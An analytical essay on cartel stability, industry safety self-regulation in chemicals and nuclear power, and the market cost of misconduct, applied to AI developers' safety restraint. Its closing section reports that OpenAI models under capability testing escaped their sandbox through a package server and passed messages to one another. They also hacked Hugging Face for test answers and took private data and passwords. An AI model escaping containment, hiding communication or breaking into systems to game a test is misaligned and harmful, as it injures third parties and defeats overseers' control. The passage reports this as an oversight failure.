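In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) compared the findings of many earlier studies. Cartels lasted about five years on average, with averages in individual samples ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Few cartels are close to the average, since many collapse within a year, many others last five to ten years, and some last for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

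A cartel that lasts five years outlasts many new companies, since about 62 per cent of firms entering an industry in the United States left it within that time. But new entrants are unusually fragile, so outlasting them is an easy standard to meet.

The averages also depend on what researchers count. The 3.7-year average comes from a study of international cartels between the world wars and excludes those that the Second World War cut short. Including them raises the average to 8.3 years. Cartels also often break down and form again. Copper producers had five between 1888 and the 1980s, lasting 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. A researcher could count these as five failures or as one arrangement with interruptions.

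### Why they end

Levenstein and Suslow also collected evidence on what ended each cartel. Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow had each classified large samples of international cartels. The last row of the table covers 19 industries that historians and economists had studied in detail.

| Sample | Cartels | Cheating or disagreement | New entrants or substitute products | War, legal action and other outside shocks |
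|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | None recorded |
| Griffin (some cartels had several causes) | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 16% | 61% |
| Detailed case studies | 50 | Cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | Just over 33% | About 25% |

The large samples combine secret cheating with open quarrels over who should get what, but the case studies separate them. Cheating ended only three of the fifty cartels in the case studies. Far more ended because outsiders entered the market or because members couldn't agree on new terms when conditions changed.

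The temptation to cheat may still have been strong. Many of these cartels had spent years building ways to detect cheating, and firms that expected to be cheated may never have formed a cartel. But these cases suggest that rivals can often solve the problem of cheating, which dominates the theory, and then fail for other reasons. Safety restraint can fail in the same ways. If the leading developers slow down, an outsider that doesn't can catch up, and a standard that suited every developer last year may suit only some of them now.

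### The railways' price wars

In the 1880s the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways, set the rate for carrying grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, found that changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the cartel's weekly prices and quantities from 1880 to 1886. The railways had also switched between cooperation and price wars.

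Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compare Porter's estimates with press reports from the time. Porter's method classifies 246 of the 328 weeks as cooperative, while the press reports indicate only 203. Both show cooperation throughout 1880. Porter estimates that the railways then spent half of 1881 and half of 1885 in price wars.

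Green and Porter's theory predicts that such wars can start even when nobody has cheated, because firms can't tell cheating from weak demand. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for it. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison found that unexpected changes in demand set off the wars, but found little evidence that sudden shifts in the railways' shares of the traffic, a possible sign of cheating, had the same effect. Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar conclusion using surprises in New York grain prices.

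The railways did return to cooperation after each war, as the theory predicts, but this was an expensive way to keep an agreement. Grain brokers learned to store their grain in Chicago until the next war brought rates down. Levenstein and Suslow rank this cartel as the least stable in their case studies, and conclude that an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success. Grain shippers benefited from the price wars, which took up one week in four, but if developers enforced safety restraint in the same way, they would skip their tests a quarter of the time.

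### The sugar refiners' weekly meetings

In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States founded the Sugar Institute. It made rules about how refiners could sell, so that secret price cuts would be easier to detect, but it never fixed prices or set quotas (Genesove and Mullin, 1999, *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*).

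Almost any term of sale could hide a discount. A refiner could invoice good sugar as damaged, or let a favoured customer pay late. The Institute therefore required a report on every sale of damaged sugar, banned discounts for large orders and limited delivery to 30 days. Large buyers in Buffalo preferred delivery by barge and were willing to pay the higher railway rate, but the Institute refused their request because barges made discounts too easy to conceal. Even so, the refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds.

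Louis Placé, a vice-president of one of the refineries, took more than 500 pages of candid notes on the weekly meetings. They record a good deal of cheating and surprisingly little punishment. When one refiner accused another of loading barges free of charge, the two argued over whether "free on board" covered the cost of loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but Placé worked out that it only reflected a quirk in the seller's bookkeeping. The meetings gave refiners a chance to clear up such mistakes before anyone retaliated.

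When a refiner really had cheated, it usually confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If it kept cheating, the others generally matched the violation and went no further. For example, after one refiner stopped following the Institute's standards for sugar, two others did the same. This resembles tit for tat with some forgiveness much more than grim trigger. Refiners threatened to abandon the whole code only in the South, where violations were widespread.

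Farrell and Maskin objected that firms that can talk to each other will negotiate their way out of punishments. The refiners met every week, but Placé's notes don't show them negotiating punishments away. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because the punishments were so mild that the refiners had little to gain by cancelling them.

The refiners also had trouble inside their own firms. Brokers earned a commission on every sale, so they had a strong reason to offer secret discounts whether or not the refiner wanted them to. One refiner moved enforcement of delivery dates from its sales department to a separate office. A developer that promises its rivals to test thoroughly may similarly need to separate the people who approve a model from those who gain from its release.

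Talk and internal discipline could not keep outsiders from selling in the market. Imported refined sugar rose from less than half a per cent of American consumption to almost 15 per cent in 1933, and Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

### Sixteen vitamin cartels and two kinds of ending

The Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other producers ran cartels in 16 vitamin products during the 1990s. Six collapsed in 1994 or 1995, while the other ten lasted until prosecution was imminent in 1999. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) uses these similar cartels to examine why some survived and others did not.

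The producers generally froze their shares of the world market and turned them into yearly sales quotas in tonnes. Managers met every three months to compare reported sales with government trade statistics. Each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so its exports were hard to hide. The members also understood that a serious breach would end the agreement and bring back low prices. When the Japanese firm Takeda resisted a cut in its vitamin C quota, its three European partners threatened to withdraw, and Takeda gave in.

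Igami and Sugaya estimated demand and costs for four of the vitamins, then compared what a firm could gain by breaking its quota with the future profits it would lose. With an annual discount factor of about 0.8, keeping to the quota was still more profitable than breaking it for vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene in 1999. For vitamin C, this had probably stopped being true for at least one member by the time the cartel collapsed in 1995. By then, Chinese producers had adopted a cheaper process and more than 20 had entered the market. The cartel had set its 1995 quotas assuming that their output would stop growing. Demand also weakened. The cartel might have survived either problem alone, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*.

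This is unusually direct support for the idea that firms cooperate while the future profits from cooperating are worth more than the gain from cheating. But the study assumes a discount factor of 0.8 and models only one of the collapses.

With quarterly checks, each round was short and the discount factor was about 0.95, well above the 0.75 that four firms need to sustain collusion in the simple pricing model. If the vitamin C producers had needed two years to detect a breach, their discount factor over that period would have been 0.64, below that threshold.

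### What lasting cartels built

Successful cartels put much of their effort into finding out what members were doing. Some European cartels sent their sales figures to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and returned the totals. Others sold everything through a joint agency, so members had no prices of their own to cut. Cartels in seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies did this, and in most of those seven they were relatively successful.

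Cartels also arranged compensation so that a breach didn't have to lead to a price war. In the citric acid cartel, a firm that sold more than its quota one year had to buy, the next year, from a member that had sold too little. The victim gained from this punishment, as in the penance that Farrell and Maskin proposed. Senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", settled the broad terms, and lower-level managers, "the sherpas", exchanged sales figures every month.

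Later evidence supports this emphasis on compensation. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for handling variations in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the break-ups, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish.

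Members could still cheat in ways the agreement didn't cover. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006), which draws on about 20 European Commission decisions, describes a cartel in graphite electrodes for steel furnaces that charged 10 per cent extra for a 28-inch electrode and 40 per cent extra for a 30-inch one. Showa Denko, a member, brought out a 28.75-inch model at the 28-inch price. The market leaders treated this as cheating and demanded that it raise the price or withdraw the model. Showa Denko withdrew the model. Another cartel required members to announce any technically new design before quoting a price for it. Developers would need such a rule far more often, because their products change with every release.

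### How well the theory fits

The evidence on cartels fits the folk theorems about patience and monitoring. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. So one member in financial trouble may be a greater danger to an agreement than a general rise in interest rates. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, a study of bromine producers before the First World War, found that discount rates, information and the design of punishments all affected whether collusion succeeded. But the producers usually settled violations by negotiating a payment, without a price war.

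The link between the number of firms and how long a cartel lasts is less clear than the theory suggests. In one American sample, 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. Some small groups may be missing from the data because they can keep prices high without a formal agreement, and large cartels usually had a trade association to organise them. A dozen developers might therefore sustain restraint if somebody collected and checked their reports, even though the simple formula suggests that a dozen is too many.

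Experience also helps, though the basic theorems leave it out. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade, mostly without success, before forming a cartel in 1894. A second cartel, formed in 1906 with a stronger association behind it, lasted 50 years. An early failure between developers would not prove that restraint was impossible, although they may have less time than the brewers did to learn from it.

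### Hidden cartels and gains that last

Researchers mostly study cartels that were caught or that left good records. Harrington warns that the cartels authorities discover may be the less effective ones, and that the Commission's decisions are written from the prosecutors' point of view. But historians prefer to write about successes, and a cartel that failed in its first month may leave no trace. These biases work in opposite directions, so nobody knows how long the average cartel lasts. Studying legal cartels avoids some of this problem, but those cartels could meet openly and sometimes had government support. Whether competition law would let AI developers do the same is a separate question.

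The greater difficulty in applying this record to AI is that a gain in technical capability, unlike a price cut, can't be reversed the next month. Suppose a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 2 points by cheating once. A penalty of about 2.2 points in the next round cancels the gain. If cheating instead gives the firm a lead worth 2 points in every round from then on, the gain is worth 20 points today, and the penalty has to be about 22. That is more than seven rounds of income for a firm that earns 3 points a round from restraint. The modest penalties that kept sugar refiners and citric acid producers to their agreements would be far too small.

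A lasting lead could also protect a cheating firm from retaliation. Without that threat, a firm may break its agreement, as Dow Chemical did in the bromine industry. Dow had agreed to leave certain markets to German producers, but when the First World War stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from punishing Dow, Dow began selling in those markets at once.

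## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

A firm has less reason to keep its word in a safety scheme than in a cartel, because much of the benefit goes to outsiders instead of raising the members' own profits. Two American industries set up safety schemes after disasters that hurt every firm in the business. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The owners of nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO has the better reputation, but its effects are much harder to measure.

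### A velvet glove

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that, in industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. The companies therefore had a collective reputation, of the kind Tirole analysed, that none could repair alone.

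In 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes specified what companies had to set up, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required continuing reductions without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices.

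Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

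The association relied instead on regular meetings, where executives of leading firms could embarrass laggards into improving, and on workshops, where engineers could exchange methods. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that members had agreed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only about one plant in ten answered all nine, which suggests that many plants took their promises lightly.

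### Who joined, and what happened to pollution

King and Lenox used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Firms whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care in 1990. Large firms, well-known firms and firms in the more polluting parts of the industry were also more likely to be members.

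Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the firms its organizers least want. Suppose membership costs 5 points a year, and the good publicity is worth 4 to a clean firm and 10 to a dirty one that expects lawsuits and protests. If nobody checks what members do, the dirty firm joins and the clean one stays out. Now suppose an inspector makes every member clean up. If cleaning up costs the dirty firm 6 points, it stays out too. If cleaning up costs 4, it joins and cleans up. Outsiders can then trust the label, which may make membership valuable enough for the clean firm to join as well.

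In a 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that those without explicit sanctions risked attracting the more polluting firms. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) draws on that work and treats this adverse selection as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with members who shirk and firms that benefit without taking part.

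The evidence that Responsible Care itself attracted dirty firms is weaker than it first appears. The association was more than a century old in 1989, so most of its 1990 members had presumably joined for other reasons. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than non-members, which fits adverse selection better, but the firms that left were dirtier than non-members too.

Membership did not make firms clean up faster. King and Lenox found that after 1990 non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Relative to similar plants, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was not statistically significant after allowing for lasting differences between firms. That stricter test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

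Comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction. Dirty firms may have joined because they found pollution hard to reduce, or firms may have joined because they were about to reduce it anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In one of their examples, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes it cheaper for the whole company to join Responsible Care, but gives it no direct reason to clean up its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if the company also uses a technique developed in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

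A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this would cancel roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. Most estimates in an earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, showed no change on average, while a few showed a 7 to 9 per cent increase in air pollution. None of these studies found that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution on average.

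A scheme can increase pollution by making its members look alike, which King and Lenox compare to a smokescreen. Without the scheme, outsiders could learn something from differences in how firms respond to public pressure. A careless member can also have less to fear from an accident, because it can point to the codes as proof that it followed normal practice.

### Fewer accidents at the same plants

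The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 of these a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69 per cent.

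The study's instrument for joining the program was the share of a firm's toxic releases that federal law already required it to cut. A firm with a high share had to spend money on those cuts anyway, so joining cost it little extra. Pollution controls such as chimney filters should not themselves prevent workers' falls or tank explosions.

The true effect is probably smaller. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the same research, reports that member plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The main model implies that without Responsible Care the members' rate would have been 4.3, nearly four times the non-member rate. It also implies that members would have had 6.7 accidents a year of the kinds most closely related to the codes, which can't be right, because the 4.3 already includes those. A simpler method,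 which pairs each member plant with a similar non-member, puts the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Even so, a firm could have made its workers safer without reducing pollution for its neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that accidents cost a company money in liability and insurance, and that managers can prevent many of them by paying attention. Workers also have good reason to cooperate. Reducing routine pollution often means rebuilding part of the plant, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so the company saved little by releasing less. Having the chief executive sign reports could therefore remind managers of something already in the company's interest, but couldn't persuade them to make a large investment for other people's benefit.

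Under a scheme without sanctions, AI developers would likewise have more reason to fix a fault that takes down their service than to pay for research into harms that would fall on the public years later.

### Adding outside auditors

In response to criticism, the association added voluntary reviews by other members in 1996 and compulsory certification by outside auditors from 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. If the lack of outside checks was the main weakness, members should then have improved relative to non-members.

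Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions at member and non-member plants, using 1996–2010 data on 821 plants. On average, they found no discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed small benefits.

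The audits were poorly suited to reducing emissions because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but did not limit how much it polluted. An early draft of the emissions study gives another likely reason the audits did little to reduce emissions. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the activities that Responsible Care had originally required, compared with 13 per cent in 1988, so much of what an auditor could insist on was already compulsory for non-members.

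The evidence that Responsible Care reduced accidents is also mixed. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents at member plants. Responsible Care may have helped only in its early years, or the rest of the industry may have caught up. The American Chemistry Council now advertises that members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the scheme from differences between the companies that join and those that don't.

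### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

Before Three Mile Island, many utility executives treated a nuclear plant like any other power station and concentrated on its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. INPO set out to make them responsible for how their plants ran, and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits the resulting self-regulation with a large part in transforming the industry's safety. Self-regulation works there through several kinds of pressure, each making the next more effective.

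The process begins with an inspection, about every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They read the paperwork and watch people work. By 2011 the programme covered 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

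INPO then discusses the findings with the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how one another's plants have done. An executive with a poorly rated plant has to face peers whose businesses that plant endangers and who are well placed to judge any excuse.

Besides embarrassing a utility, a poor INPO rating raises its insurance costs every year, even if no accident happens. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Because the insurer is a mutual, the other members also help pay when a utility has an accident that better management would have prevented.

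GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, pointed out that INPO has no legal power over a company that still refuses to improve. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why peer pressure needed the regulator's support. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peers' disapproval had much more force once the plant was earning nothing. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company soon replaced its top executives.

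INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff will speak freely, but this means customers and neighbours can't use them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, compared 56 INPO reports it had obtained with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems that INPO had raised, and accused the regulator of keeping the industry's self-criticism from the public, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

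### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran better after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s the average was below one a year. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement to credit to INPO, because every operator belonged, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators redesigned control rooms and improved training. Operators also had a financial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. The improvement after 1979 would look much the same whichever of these factors contributed most.

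The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. In 1985 an NRC commissioner put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50 per cent, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO. If nothing had improved, the chance of 20 years without one would also have been about 50 per cent. If the risk had fallen tenfold, that chance would have been 93 per cent. Forty years without one are stronger evidence, but they are still only about three and a half times as likely under the lower risk as under the original one.

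The nuclear industry has also had near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor NRC inspectors had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

### Which of the conditions AI developers share

Both industries had a common reputation to protect, so that alone can't explain why INPO had more force. But the threat was more severe in nuclear power. Three Mile Island kept the industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, *Changing Business as Usual*, 2011). Reactor owners also share liability. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if the damage to the public exceeds the insurance of the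 plant that caused it. AI developers share a reputation too, since a disaster with one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they have no such common liability, and a developer might expect to gain a disgraced rival's customers.

Inspection is possible in both industries too, and the experience of certification suggests that what inspectors examine matters more than whether they come from outside. INPO's teams watch operators at work and judge them against practices that the industry broadly agrees on. Outside experts can test an AI model and watch how its developer handles the results. But a reactor runs for decades, so inspectors can return to the same equipment, while a developer may replace its model within months. Developers and their critics also disagree about what counts as adequate testing. Still, there are fewer leading developers than there were nuclear utilities,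 so a small inspectorate could visit them often.

Of the conditions that affect self-regulation, competition is the least favourable for AI. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity at regulated prices to customers in their own area. An engineer from one utility could study another's plant closely without learning how to take its customers, and the plant's owner could often recover the cost of safety work through its rates. Chemical companies competed for customers and had no regulated rates through which to recover such costs.

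The history of nuclear power suggests that weak competition matters more for starting a self-regulation scheme than for keeping it. *Competitive markets can be tough on nuclear plant financial performance, GAO says* (Rorie, 2025) reports that some American reactors now sell in competitive markets, which can strain their finances. INPO survived the change, and the industry's rate of automatic shutdowns stayed low. Even in those markets, however, one reactor operator gains little from another's methods, because both sell the same electricity at a price neither controls. AI developers compete for the same users and engineers, and their working methods are part of what they sell. They would be reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect them, so an AI version of INPO would probably need its own inspectors, who would agree not to work for a competitor for some time afterwards.

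Both schemes had some backing from a regulator, but only the nuclear regulator could close a plant on safety grounds with a single licensing decision, and only INPO had shown that it would pass on what it knew. King and Lenox, citing Rees, call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that informed outsiders may have to impose the sanctions, because a trade association lacks the legal freedom and the independence to do so.

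Critics thought the NRC was rather lenient. POGO complained that since 1984 it had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any improvement. GAO was less worried about the NRC's relationship with INPO, and found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. If the critics were right, INPO's success may have owed less to the regulator than Rees's account implies. But a regulator that is lenient about many rules can still frighten the industry if it occasionally shuts a plant for months, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

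Offshore oil provides some evidence that regulation matters. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high among offshore workers in US waters as among those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission took this as a sign that safety depends more on culture and regulation than on the nature of the work. The figures don't adjust for differences in the wells or the workforce, but with a gap this large, it seems unlikely that concern for its reputation makes a company equally careful everywhere.

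Unlike reactor owners, AI developers don't need a licence to operate. An institute that found one of them cutting corners could tell its other members, its insurers or the public, but it would have no equivalent of the NRC to call on. The institute would also need to stay out of politics. The commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards, was also the industry's chief lobbyist and regularly opposed rules that would raise costs. Industry representatives told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could easily meet.

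## What unsafe conduct costs a firm in sales, share price and staff

Shareholders own the extra future profit that a firm earns from its customers' trust. So if investors expect misconduct to drive customers away, the share price should fall as soon as the misconduct becomes public. Economists use that fall to estimate the value of the lost reputation.

### Putting a price on a lost reputation

The method is called an event study. Researchers first use past prices to work out how a share normally moves with the stock market. They then compare its return on the day of the news, R, with the return they would have expected given the market's return that day, M:

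abnormal return = R − (α + βM),

where α is the share's usual drift and β is its usual response to the market.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On the day newspapers report that it skipped safety tests, the market rises 1 per cent and the company's shares fall 5 per cent. The abnormal return is −6.2 per cent, a loss of $620 million. If the company is likely to pay $150 million in fines and damages and $200 million to repair its product, the remaining $270 million is the estimated reputational loss.

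Because the reputational loss is whatever remains, any error in the other figures carries over into it. If investors actually expected fines and damages of $300 million, the reputational loss falls to $120 million. The remainder also includes costs that have little to do with reputation, such as stricter rules for the whole industry. Many shares move 2 per cent on a day without any news, so a single case is weak evidence and the method needs many cases. Averaging over 100 unrelated cases reduces that noise to about 0.2 per cent.

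### Fraud and pollution

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 firms that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38 per cent of their market value when the news came out. About 9 points of that corrected a price that the false accounts had inflated, and about 3 points reflected expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining 25 or so were lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would deal with the firm on worse terms. This loss was larger at firms that relied more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's theory of quality premiums predicts.

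These figures cover only firms that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues suggest that the chance of being caught was very roughly 40 to 80 per cent. A firm that inflated its value by a dollar lost that dollar and another $3.08 if it was caught, so even at a 40 per cent chance its expected loss was about $1.63. That is a bad bargain for shareholders, though perhaps not for a manager who sells their shares before the firm is caught.

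The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms accused of breaking environmental laws also lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis for the original period and for more recent cases, and found no significant reputational loss in either.

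The pollution estimates are less precise than this agreement suggests. The 2005 study covered 478 violations but had documented fines for only 148 of them, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. In an earlier version of the research, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), Lott, Karpoff and Rankine could explain very little of the variation in penalties between firms, so investors reading the first press report would have had to guess the size of the fine.

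The usual explanation for the contrast is that a firm loses money when it harms the people it trades with. False accounts deceive investors and lenders, who can demand better terms next time. Pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may never have bought anything from the firm. But fraud also differs from pollution in showing that managers lie about money, which gives investors reason to doubt everything else the firm has reported.

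John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo made a cleaner comparison in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), because all their cases involved penalties from British financial regulators. On average, the firms' market value fell by almost nine times the fine. But only firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses, and share prices did not fall when the victims were third parties. This is discouraging for AI, since many of the worst accidents people fear would injure third parties.

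### When customers are the ones at risk

A fatal crash should be expensive for an airline because the passengers at risk are its customers. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost about 2 per cent of their market value after crashes that were their fault, but had no significant loss after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained less than half of the loss. A year earlier, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman had studied crashes regardless of fault and found an average loss of about 1 per cent, far below the cost of the accidents to society. They also found that passenger demand hardly changed after a crash.

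The two results are compatible if investors can tell carelessness from bad luck. But investors would have had to guess the cause of a crash correctly within days, and official investigators often take a year or more to establish it.

Researchers have also disagreed about product recalls. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that makers of drugs and cars lost far more in market value than a recall cost them directly, and that their competitors lost value too. In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the data on cars and found little evidence of a significant loss.

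The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it is to separate reputation from direct costs, even in a very large case. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that pilots had been told little about repeatedly pushed the nose down. In the two trading days after the second crash, Boeing's shares fell by about 11 per cent, or roughly $27 billion. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, mostly for compensating airlines and for disrupted production. That is about two-thirds of the fall, but investors couldn't have foreseen the bill, because nobody knew in March 2019 that American regulators would ground the aircraft for 20 months. Measuring the share price over a longer period would capture more of the damage, but after early 2020 it would also include the effects of the pandemic.

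Boeing's customers had few alternatives. Airlines cancelled more Boeing orders in 2019 than they placed, but Airbus, the only other large manufacturer, had already sold several years of production. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of the planes.

Diners who learn that a restaurant has poor hygiene can easily eat elsewhere. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated that revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Inspection scores improved, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

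Later research cast doubt on that last figure. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed in 2019 that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. It fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Their criticism concerns only illness, so diners may well have rewarded good grades with more revenue without becoming any safer. A safety grade for AI models could have the same weakness if it measured what inspectors can easily score instead of what causes accidents.

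### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models found unknown flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages, and used that server to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and passwords.

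Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and admitted its involvement on 21 July. If the models had broken into a company with weaker defences, the public might have learned of it much later.

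OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards that make models refuse such work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. That doesn't explain why it ran these tests without the monitoring it already used on many training runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One internal team had also seen models leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI does not explain in its account why it left the monitoring out, so all this could be corner-cutting or an oversight.

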